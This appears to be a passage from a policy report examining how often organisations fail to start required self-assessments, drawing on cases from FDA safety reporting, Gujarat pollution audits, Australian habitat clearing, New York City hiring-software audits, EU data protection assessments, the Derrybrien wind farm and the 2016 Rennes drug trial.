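When a patient in a drug trial has a serious and unexpected reaction, the sponsor must judge whether the drug may have caused it. If the sponsor suspects the drug, it must send an expedited report to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial. The FDA tightened this rule in September 2010 to reduce the number of these reports. The new version took effect in March 2011 and, according to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021), clarified that sponsors should not report individual cases where there is little reason to believe that the drug was the cause. The FDA added detailed guidance in December 2012.

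FDA staff reviewed the reports that sponsors had sent and published the result as *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016). In the agency's cancer office, only 14% of the expedited reports were informative, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

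Theory predicts this pattern where reporting takes little effort and the law punishes only omissions. Excessive reporting mostly harms people other than those who report. Doctors in the trial also receive the reports, and after many irrelevant ones they may read the next less carefully.

Sponsors may also have been unsure what caused the events. Cancer patients are often seriously ill before they take the drug, so a single heart attack or infection reveals little about whether the drug was responsible. For events that are common among such patients, the 2010 rule requires a report when a comparison of groups shows that they occur more often in patients who take the drug, but early in a trial a sponsor may have too few patients for a clear comparison. Uncertainty would lead sponsors both to send needless reports and to miss required ones, while fear of punishment would lead mostly to needless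 reports. Jarow and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they examined reports that sponsors had sent and had no matching sample of events that sponsors had not reported.

For the same reason, the 14% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous reactions went unreported. Sponsors who report nearly everything might miss almost nothing, or they might still overlook a few important reactions. The share of needless triggers may also be lower than the 86% of reports that were uninformative, because a report might satisfy the rule without giving the FDA any new information.

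The FDA's reviewers have an interest in the answer too, since they have to read the reports. But they would be blamed for missing a dangerous drug, so they also have a reason not to dismiss useful warnings. Their judgment is probably the best available.

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make the threshold judgment more uniform. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* quotes Chuk, who worked on the study, calling for consistent thresholds for deciding whether a drug caused an event. Jarow and colleagues asked sponsors to find and fix the causes of over-reporting, according to RAPS, a society for professionals in medical regulation. Apostolia Tsimberidou, a cancer researcher in Houston, suggested in a response that the FDA, companies, IRBs and investigators develop standard electronic forms with fixed terms. Common forms would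 make reports easier to compare, but a sponsor would still risk much more by not reporting an event than by reporting one unnecessarily.

### Who pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the decider's incentives, which neither the wizard nor the FDA's review did, and measured what happened to pollution as well as to paperwork. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by an outside firm. 3ie (2019), which funded the experiment, describes Gujarat as the only Indian state with such a system. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and water. A reading above the legal limit can trigger enforcement, in which the regulator fines the plant or shuts it down.

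*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that chose and paid their own auditors. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so it seems many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

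The researchers worked with the state regulator and took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with these features:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
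- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also checked readings at a sample of those plants without telling the auditors in advance.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, and roughly 5% under the new one. The results for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, show how auditors had been misreporting. This table gives the share of readings just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

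| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The engineers' checks rule out real clean-up as the main reason readings clustered below the limit, although theory predicts that plants will clean up just enough to comply when compliance is cheap. At plants under the old system, 59% of the engineers' particle readings were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'. Reporting a lower number cost less than installing a filter. Anyone who studies clustering in official records needs such an independent measurement to tell whether developers have changed their projects or only the descriptions.

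Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules had changed who employed them and how likely they were to be checked. The improvement therefore can't be explained by a different set of more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a modest but real drop. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the drop came from water pollution, and nearly all of it from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

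The regulator's enforcement habits explain that uneven result. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much more likely to lead to serious action against the worst polluters than against other plants. The size of the drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

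Under both the old system and the new one, roughly 30% of the plants that appeared to need an audit each year submitted none. Their usual excuse was that the rule didn't apply to them. Some had closed or changed their products, and the regulator had previously excused others, so these were not all missed triggers. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system. Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally can make an assessment more honest once it begins, but doesn't stop a plant from deciding that it doesn't need one.

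The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not assign it separately. They also doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the checks, since auditors could have kept the money. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though their cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

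IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* reports that the Gujarat regulator found the results convincing enough to issue new audit guidelines based on them. Other fields could copy central payment fairly easily, but the repeat measurements would be harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, whereas two teams that test an AI model for dangerous abilities may use different methods and have no agreed limit to compare the results with.

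### More inspections at random

In a separate experiment at the same time, the researchers tested whether the regulator could get better results by visiting plants more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). According to J-PAL's summary for a general audience, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants, and the extra visits brought the chosen ones up to the minimum frequency the rules already required. The regulator had been falling short because it had too few inspectors.

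Compliance rose only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. It might visit one of these ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. Random visits mostly reached ordinary plants, where inspectors were unlikely to find a violation serious enough to punish. If 5 plants in 100 were extreme polluters, a hundred random inspections would include about five visits to them in total. A regulator that suspected all five could visit each ten times and still have 50 inspections left for the others.

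Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses plants to inspect and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That ratio depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the measured results.

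The finding is an argument against rigid schedules that treat every plant alike, at least where inspectors are scarce. It doesn't support letting plants decide when they are inspected, because the regulator used its discretion to target likely offenders, whereas a plant would have an incentive to keep inspectors away. The experiment also didn't test a schedule that varied with risk, such as monthly visits for large dye works and yearly visits for small ones. Such a schedule might have done better than equal treatment without relying on an official's judgment.

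The regulator's hunches were based on poor information about plant pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. A regulator that visits only the plants it suspects won't learn much about the rest, so a heavily polluting plant with a good reputation could go unnoticed for years. Random inspections are an inefficient way to catch the worst offenders, but a good way to find out how many the regulator has been missing. A regulator could choose a small share of its inspections at random and use the rest on the most likely offenders.

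## Counts and surveys of assessments that were never started

A skipped assessment leaves no report, but the activity often leaves other traces, such as satellite images of cleared woodland or job advertisements on public websites. Researchers can check which of these activities were assessed, and so find cases that nobody submitted for review.

A count of companies that have published no assessment is hard to turn into a miss rate, which is the number of missed triggers divided by the number of cases that met the condition. Suppose researchers count 1,000 such companies. There could be up to 500 missed triggers if the rule applied to 500 of them, but at most five if it applied to only five. To find out how many companies the rule applied to, researchers need facts that each company usually keeps to itself.

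### Cleared habitat in Australia

Under the EPBC Act, Australian developers judge for themselves whether an action is likely to have a significant impact and so needs a referral. In *Lots of loss with little scrutiny*, Ward and colleagues (2019) looked for clearing that nobody had referred. They laid satellite-derived maps of forest and woodland loss over the distributions of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. They counted cleared land within any of those distributions as a loss of potential habitat, then worked out how much of it developers had referred.

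More than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, an area larger than Tasmania, disappeared between 2000, when the EPBC Act came into force, and 2017. Over 93% of this loss, more than 7 million hectares, went without federal scrutiny because developers had not referred it. The Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost a quarter of its potential habitat, and the koala lost 2.3%, or about a million hectares.

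The koala figures show why 93% is not a rate of lawbreaking. If a million hectares is 2.3% of the koala's potential habitat, the total is about 43 million hectares, and much of that probably has no koalas in it. A farmer who clears five hectares there may be right that the impact on the species is insignificant, in which case the farmer doesn't have to refer the clearing. Some of the clearing was also exempt because it continued a lawful use from before July 2000. For example, a grazier who had cut back regrowth in the same paddocks every ten years since the 1980s might have had nothing to refer.

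The percentage also measures land rather than decisions, so it is not a miss rate. Suppose one cattle station clears 930 hectares without a referral, and 35 housing developers each refer a plot of two hectares. Then 93% of the cleared land was never referred, but only one of the 36 parties chose not to refer. In the reverse case, thousands of small clearings may each seem harmless but together remove a large part of a species' habitat. A test that considers one action at a time can miss that loss even if every farmer applies it correctly.

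Other features of the method make it undercount. Its maps cover only forest and woodland, so it leaves out species that lost grassland. It also leaves out protected matters other than species and ecological communities, such as World Heritage properties.

The study gives stronger evidence about who makes referrals. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers reported that urban developers, mining companies and commercial developers made almost all the referrals for habitat loss. Agricultural developers made only 1.3%, although clearing for pasture is the main cause of the loss. The exemption for existing uses favours farmers and must explain some of that gap. It could explain all of it only if it covered nearly all agricultural clearing, which is hard to believe for more than 7 million hectares.

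The researchers don't know why so few people refer. They suggest that some landholders assess their own clearing as insignificant, some want to avoid the expense, and others don't know about the Act or ignore it. Only people or companies with an annual turnover above A$10 million had to pay the A$6,577 referral fee, so it can't have deterred most farmers, but ecological surveys and delay might have. Fear of refusal is a weaker explanation, because the government let 99% of referred actions proceed, sometimes with conditions.

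Enforcement was rare and uneven. In 2015 a court case over the clearing of half a hectare of a critically endangered ecosystem ended in fines of A$200,000 for the electricity company Powercor and its contractor Vemco, which had not referred the clearing. Other landholders cleared much larger areas without being taken to court. For a company that would owe the fee and expected a fine of that size, the fee alone would be worth paying if the chance of detection were above about 3.3%. Satellite images make clearing easier to detect, but someone in government still has to look at them and prove the impact was significant.

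Because the approval rate is so high, referral would probably not have stopped most of this clearing, though it might have led to conditions that saved part of the habitat. The Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) describes a later University of Queensland study, led by Natalya Maitz, of habitat cleared by referred projects in Queensland and New South Wales from 2000 to 2015. Projects that the government had judged unlikely to have a significant impact cleared 8,176 hectares of threatened species habitat, about half of all such habitat that referred projects cleared.

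The share was higher for some species. Projects that the government let through without further assessment accounted for 82% of the potential habitat that the spotted-tail quoll, a small marsupial predator, lost to referred projects. Maitz blames poor government decisions. That may be right, but the area lost doesn't prove it alone, because a hundred insignificant projects can clear as much land as one significant project. Showing that officials judged wrongly would require checking the individual files.

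Referred projects in these two states cleared about 16,000 hectares of threatened species habitat, while unreferred clearing across Australia came to more than 7 million hectares. The two studies cover different areas and periods, so their totals are only roughly comparable, but even perfect screening decisions could have affected only a small part of the loss. The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2020 that the environment department's administration of referrals, assessments and approvals was not effective. Better administration would help with the projects developers refer, but it wouldn't make them refer the rest.

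Ward and colleagues' data end in 2017, eight years before Parliament narrowed the exemption for existing uses. Repeating the study now could get researchers closer to a miss rate. They could use maps and old images to identify where the exemption no longer applies and which sites landholders have cleared there. They could then ask ecologists to judge, for a random sample of those sites, whether the impact on a protected species was likely to be significant. Those judgements would be slow to make and open to dispute because the habitat would already be gone.

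### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

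Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit under New York City's AI hiring law. Under the city's rules, the law applies if an employer relies only on a hiring tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For example, the law applies if a software score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and an interview and a written test count for 30% each. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers the test to 20%, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and many of the same people will probably get the jobs.

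Outsiders can't see those weights, and many employers may never have set any. A recruiter who glances at a score before reading an application could honestly call it one factor among several. Whether it was the most important factor depends on the recruiter's own thinking.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

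Despite these low numbers, the other employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, because they don't know whether the rule applies. They list seven possible explanations, which imply different miss rates.

| Why a search finds nothing | Has the employer missed a trigger? |
|---|---|
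| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | No, but it has broken the duty to publish |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, and the law allows this |
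| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | No, but it may have broken the duty to post them clearly |

The miss rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, and only the 14 with published reports had done an audit, the miss rate would be 30%. If 140 did, it would be 90%. Both figures fit what the students found.

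The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the search had not found, so even trained investigators miss some compliance. The last had stopped using its tools for jobs based in New York City, much as a road builder might shorten a road to stay below a threshold. The replies show that employers use their discretion heavily, but nobody checked whether the 23 were right. Employers may also have been more willing to reply if they had an answer they were comfortable giving.

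Most of the employers in the sample had hired recent graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also searched within months of the start of enforcement, when some employers might still have been waiting for an auditor.

Employers may also be hiding their worst results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people at audit firms interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. An employer risks up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but publishing bad results could help someone bring a much larger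 discrimination case. The same incentive discourages developers from starting assessments whose findings might be expensive. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to unaudited tools.

A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, because the city keeps no public collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications.

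The two percentages count different things, so they don't show that nearly all of these companies are breaking the law. A program that only stores applications and schedules interviews needs no audit, while one that ranks applicants may need one, depending on how recruiters use the ranking and whether the job falls under the city's law. Still, the gap is large enough to justify an investigation by someone with the power to ask companies what they use.

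The city's enforcement agency has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

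Complaints would be scarce even if the hotline worked, because the people best placed to complain about a missed trigger often don't know about it. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the score had. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply also won't send the notice that might have alerted the applicant.

The Comptroller also rechecked the agency's reviews. The agency had looked at 32 companies and identified one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the quality of the audits or the independence of the auditors. This comparison is a serious criticism of the agency, but it provides little evidence about missed triggers. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the sample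 excluded the companies most likely to have skipped one.

According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the agency had arranged for the city's technology office to help it decide which tools the law covers, but did not consistently use that help. Without it, the agency would have struggled to challenge an employer that claimed the law did not apply to it.

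In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the agency relied on complaints and received very few. It agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But, as Timko and Schmidt report, it declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those two steps would have helped most to show how many employers skip the audit.

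The agency has since gained more staff, more money and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. If the agency could obtain such lists from a random sample of employers, it could estimate for the first time how many use tools that might need an audit. It would still need to find out how much weight each employer gives the tools' scores.

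### Screening in the EU's own institutions

EU institutions, agencies and other bodies must carry out DPIAs under a separate regulation, whose test closely matches the GDPR's. Their regulator, the EDPS, can ask them about cases they decided not to assess. It surveyed them in 2020 and 2024.

In 2020 the EDPS received 40 replies to its survey. Most of the bodies had not yet finished a DPIA, and only four had finished more than two. A low count was to be expected, because the DPIA requirement had applied to them for little more than a year and operations the EDPS had cleared under an older system had a two-year grace period. The survey is more useful as evidence about screening, because the EDPS also asked each body for its two latest screening records. Most followed the usual two-criteria rule, with one point for each criterion.

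One record concerned the monitoring of staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic. The body collected information about symptoms among employees and their households. It ticked the criterion for sensitive data and answered "no" to all the others that the EDPS discusses, which gave the operation one point. The EDPS thought that household members, particularly children, could well count as vulnerable. It also noted that symptoms might automatically bar an employee from the office, which could count as an automated decision with a significant effect. Ticking either criterion would have raised the score to two.

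The EDPS objected that the form asked for no reasons, so nobody could tell whether the body had considered the children and rejected the point or had never thought of them. It did not conclude that the body had made the wrong decision. Another body sent a form on which it had ticked "no" for every criterion and written nothing else. A third ticked the box for health data, then explained that the processing posed no risk because the data were very limited. A reader can at least check that explanation, even if it looks like an attempt to argue away the result.

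The replies also suggest that data protection officers, rather than controllers, usually notice when a DPIA is needed. One officer wrote that the officer usually raised the matter, and that "it has never come from a controller in practice". Another said that controllers saw no benefit in a DPIA and did one only when the officer insisted. These are individual accounts from people who may overestimate their own importance. If they are typical, though, a body with a busy part-time officer will probably miss more triggers than one with a full-time officer, even if both use the same form.

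*EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that the 72 bodies surveyed had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018, so the practice had spread considerably since the first survey. But three bodies had each done more than 20, while 41 had done one or none. When the EDPS asked for recent examples, 31 bodies had nothing to send, either because they had never done a DPIA or because none of theirs fell within the request.

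That is 43% of the bodies, but the figure doesn't measure how many required DPIAs were missed. A small agency that handles little beyond its own staff records may not need any, and a large one that has done 20 may have skipped another 20. The total of 242 also includes an unknown number of DPIAs that the rules did not require, which bodies did to understand a project better or design it with more privacy.

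Only 12 of the 72 bodies said they routinely screened every new processing operation. This may be the most important result for self-triggering, because a body that screens only some operations must first decide which ones to screen. Suppose an agency starts 40 operations in a year, screens the ten that seem sensitive and finds that four need a DPIA. Even perfect screening records would contain nothing about the other 30. Thirty-one bodies had done fewer than ten screenings in total.

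García Sánchez also reports that the bodies seemed to have no structural problem recognising or interpreting risks. Several identified risks correctly at the screening stage but left them out of the DPIA itself, often because the template had no suitable place for them. At least some bodies therefore judged risks better at screening than in the full assessment. Of the 79 DPIAs that the EDPS received, 37 did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and many concentrated on information security instead.

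This counts against the idea that controllers routinely misunderstand the criteria. It doesn't rule out missed triggers, because the EDPS asked for DPIAs in 2024 and so mostly saw cases where the body had already decided that the risk was high enough. A body that recognises risks well in those cases may still overlook them in a project that nobody thought to screen. The bodies also had unusually good support. Each has a data protection officer, and 70 of the 72 used the supervisor's guidance. A small private company with neither would probably do worse.

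The controller also decides whether enough risk remains to require a prior consultation. The EDPS expected few of these consultations and received even fewer. Several bodies said their safeguards had always reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Each of them could be right, but only 26 of the 79 DPIAs recorded any advice from the data protection officer on whether to consult, so in most cases the EDPS could not tell whether anyone had questioned the controller's conclusion.

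Both surveys depend on what the bodies chose to tell their own regulator. In 2020 the EDPS promised not to name bodies except as good examples, to encourage frank answers. It could learn more from a sample that the bodies don't choose. EU institutions keep registers of how they use personal data, so the EDPS could pick 200 entries at random, screen them itself and check whether those that needed a DPIA had one. If 40 entries needed a DPIA and ten of those had none, the miss rate would be about 25%, though with only 40 cases the true rate could be roughly 14% to 40%.

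### Fines for missing DPIAs

When a regulator fines a controller for skipping a DPIA, it has examined the case and concluded that one was required. In May 2020 the Finnish data protection authority fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for tracking employees' vehicles without doing a DPIA. The case closely resembles the ICO's example of a sales firm with company cars. For a developer that expected a fine of this size and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be €800, which is less than many DPIAs cost.

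The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the messaging company Discord €800,000 in November 2022 for several breaches, including its failure to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Discord had decided that it didn't need one, but the CNIL disagreed because of the volume of data and because minors use the service. Discord then carried out two DPIAs, which concluded that its processing was not likely to be high-risk. A regulator can infer little from that conclusion when it comes from a company that has just argued that it didn't need a DPIA.

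Fines don't measure how common such mistakes are. A regulator that doubles its inspections may impose twice as many fines even if controllers are becoming more careful, and one that never inspects will impose none. When a single fine covers several breaches, as Discord's did, the total doesn't show how much was for the missing DPIA. Fines do prove that some controllers miss the trigger, including large companies with legal departments, and they give a minimum number of missed triggers among the cases regulators happened to examine.

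## Case reports from wind power, drug testing and contact tracing

Counts and fines show that people miss triggers, but rarely how. Courts and inspectors sometimes reconstruct a single case in enough detail to establish who made the threshold judgment and what that person knew.

### The Derrybrien wind farm

In October 2003 a bog gave way on a mountain in County Galway, Ireland, where workers were building the country's largest wind farm. The slide displaced half a million cubic metres of peat, according to Galway Bay FM's *An Bord Pleanala refuses substitute consent for Derrybrien windfarm*. The European Commission later told the EU's Court of Justice that the peat had polluted a river, killed about 50,000 fish and done lasting damage to their spawning beds.

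The developer had applied in January 1998 to build the first 46 turbines, and got permission that March. At the time, neither list in the EU's EIA directive mentioned wind farms. But building 46 turbines on a bog requires digging out peat, quarrying stone and laying roads. All three activities were in Annex II, so they needed an EIA if they were likely to have significant effects.

The Irish planning authorities, not the developer, made this threshold judgment. According to *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-215/06, they reasoned that the peat extraction and roads were minor aspects of a wind farm, so Annex II didn't apply and they didn't need to consider how serious the effects might be. The listed works therefore didn't trigger an assessment because they were treated as part of a wind farm, which wasn't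 itself on the list.

The court rejected this reasoning. Works that are a small part of a project can still have significant effects, and these works were not small. The site covered 200 hectares of bog on a mountainside near a river, with peat up to 5.5 metres deep. Ireland didn't dispute those facts, and the authorities could have established them without a full EIA.

The developer had submitted environmental statements with its applications, as Irish law required, but the statements did not examine soil stability, which the court called fundamental when a project involves excavation. Ireland replied that the builders' methods had caused the landslide and that no EIA could have anticipated it. The court could find a breach without deciding whether this was true, because the duty to assess doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Although this is a guess, a study of soil stability might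 well have led the builders to choose other methods.

The gap in the list explains only the first 46 turbines. Annex II included wind farms for applications from 14 March 1999 onwards. This change was necessary, but it didn't make officials apply the list. The authorities approved 25 more turbines in 2001 and a change of turbine type in 2002 without an adequate EIA. In May 2003, five months before the bog slid, the developer also received a licence to fell forest on the site, again without the assessment that Irish law required.

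The court also condemned a wider Irish practice called retention permission. A developer that had built something without permission could apply for it afterwards, and permission granted this way had the same legal effect as permission obtained in advance. The court warned that this could encourage developers not to check whether their projects needed an EIA, which the theory of enforcement would also predict.

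Ireland then created a special procedure for projects built without a required EIA, but neither the wind farm's operator nor the authorities used it for Derrybrien. Talks with the Commission continued until the end of 2017 without agreement, according to a statement in the Oireachtas parliamentary record. In November 2019, in case C-261/18, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay €5 million at once and €15,000 for every further day of delay. The court's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019) explains that a state must still assess such a project after it has started operating. The assessment must cover harm since the project was completed as well as future effects, and may lead the authorities to withdraw their consent.

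The owner of the Derrybrien wind farm, a subsidiary of the state-controlled Electricity Supply Board, applied for retrospective consent in August 2020, and the national planning board refused it in February 2022. The company closed the wind farm the next month, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*. The state had paid €15.98 million in penalties by December 2022, a minister told the Oireachtas (2022), and a last instalment of €1.245 million brought the total to €17.225 million. Central government paid these penalties more than 16 years after the landslide, so they can have little influence on a local planner deciding whether the next project needs an EIA.

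### The trial of BIA 10-2474

In January 2016 a man died in a drug trial in the French city of Rennes, and five other volunteers went to hospital. All were healthy people testing BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial and hired a French firm, Biotrial, to run it. Two inspectors from IGAS, the French inspectorate for social affairs, investigated the accident and reconstructed what each party knew and when (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquête sur des incidents graves*).

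Volunteers in this part of the trial took one dose a day for ten days, in groups of eight. Six people in each group received the drug and two a placebo. Groups on 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg had finished without a serious event, and the 50 mg group began on Wednesday 6 January. The inspectors give this sequence for the Sunday and Monday that followed:

- **Sunday, about 18:30.** Other volunteers alert staff to the condition of a man who has taken five doses. A doctor finds alarming signs.
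- **20:23.** Biotrial's on-call doctor asks for his transfer to Rennes University Hospital.
- **Overnight.** The hospital raises the possibility of sending him back if his scan is normal. Biotrial's duty doctor refuses because the firm can't monitor him properly.
- **Monday, 05:12.** He scores 14 on the Glasgow scale, where 15 means fully alert.
- **From 08:00.** Biotrial gives the other seven volunteers their sixth dose.
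- **About 09:00.** A Biotrial doctor rings the hospital for news.
- **09:56.** His score has fallen to 8, which generally indicates a coma.
- **Afternoon.** Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing.

On Monday morning, Biotrial's team needed to judge whether one volunteer's illness was serious enough to stop dosing the others, but they never really did. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back and that the hospital hadn't called. One answer was that nobody had asked themselves the question. Yet Biotrial's transfer letter from the night before had mentioned a possible link with the drug, and the doctor who gave the Monday doses knew about the transfer.

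No written rule required them to consider the question. The trial protocol distinguished "severe" events, which prevent someone from carrying on with daily activities, from "serious" ones, which endanger life or put someone in hospital. It required a halt to dose increases if at least four people in a group had similar severe reactions related to the drug. The threshold was six for abnormal laboratory results, heart traces or vital signs. Only six people in each group took the drug, so unless the placebo also caused such abnormalities, all six had to have them before the rule applied. The protocol set no threshold for serious events and didn't state when to stop dosing within a group. Biotrial had a great many procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation.

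Despite these gaps, the protocol broke no rule and resembled others of its kind, though at least one trial of a similar drug required a halt to dose increases after a serious event. The inspectors instead faulted Biotrial for not checking the man's condition before dosing the other volunteers, and for not telling them about his illness or asking for their consent again. They also blamed both companies for reporting late. The companies suspended dosing on Monday but didn't formally notify the regulator of the serious events until Thursday. The law was confusing on this point, because it required immediate reports of new safety facts but allowed up to seven days for unexpected life-threatening reactions.

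Bial said it was satisfied that the inspectors had found its protocol lawful, according to AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016). It also defended the 50 mg dose. Repeated 10 mg doses had built up in the body by a factor of about 1.7, so repeated 50 mg doses should have led to about the same exposure as a single 85 mg dose, and volunteers had already taken 100 mg at once without notable ill effects. Experts convened by the French regulator suspected that the drug might accumulate faster above about 40 mg. The inspectors couldn't settle this, but they considered the jump from 20 to 50 mg not cautious enough, partly because Bial and Biotrial made it without blood-level data from the 20 mg group.

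Biotrial argued that the hospital had a duty to keep it informed, that no regulation required it to ask for news, and that it knew of no significant new medical information at 08:00. The inspectors answered that they were criticizing this lack of information. A phone call would have revealed that the man's condition had worsened around dawn. Biotrial also complained that IGAS had denied it a fair hearing, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. IGAS (2016) replied that it had sent both companies a draft and printed their answers in the final report.

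An earlier threshold judgment had made the later one more dangerous. Bial did not expect the drug to be high-risk, so it took no special precautions against exposing several people at once, such as dosing one volunteer in each group ahead of the rest. The French regulator accepted Bial's view, which had some basis. RAPS reports that the regulator's experts found Bial had tested the drug properly on animals, and that those tests showed no toxicity comparable to what happened in Rennes.

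A local ethics committee had also reviewed the trial, and made useful comments on other matters but none on how fast the doses would rise. From 2013 to 2015, Biotrial submitted 55 of the 72 drug protocols the committee received. The inspectors thought this familiarity could make the committee less vigilant. French lawmakers had already decided to assign protocols to committees at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

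After the accident, the French health minister asked sponsors to immediately report any hospitalisation of a healthy volunteer as a new safety fact, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes*. A hospitalisation is easy to recognise, and sponsors would not have to judge its cause before reporting it. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on first-in-human trials, revised in July 2017, calls for protocols to define when to stop dosing an individual, a group and the whole trial. At a minimum, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group.

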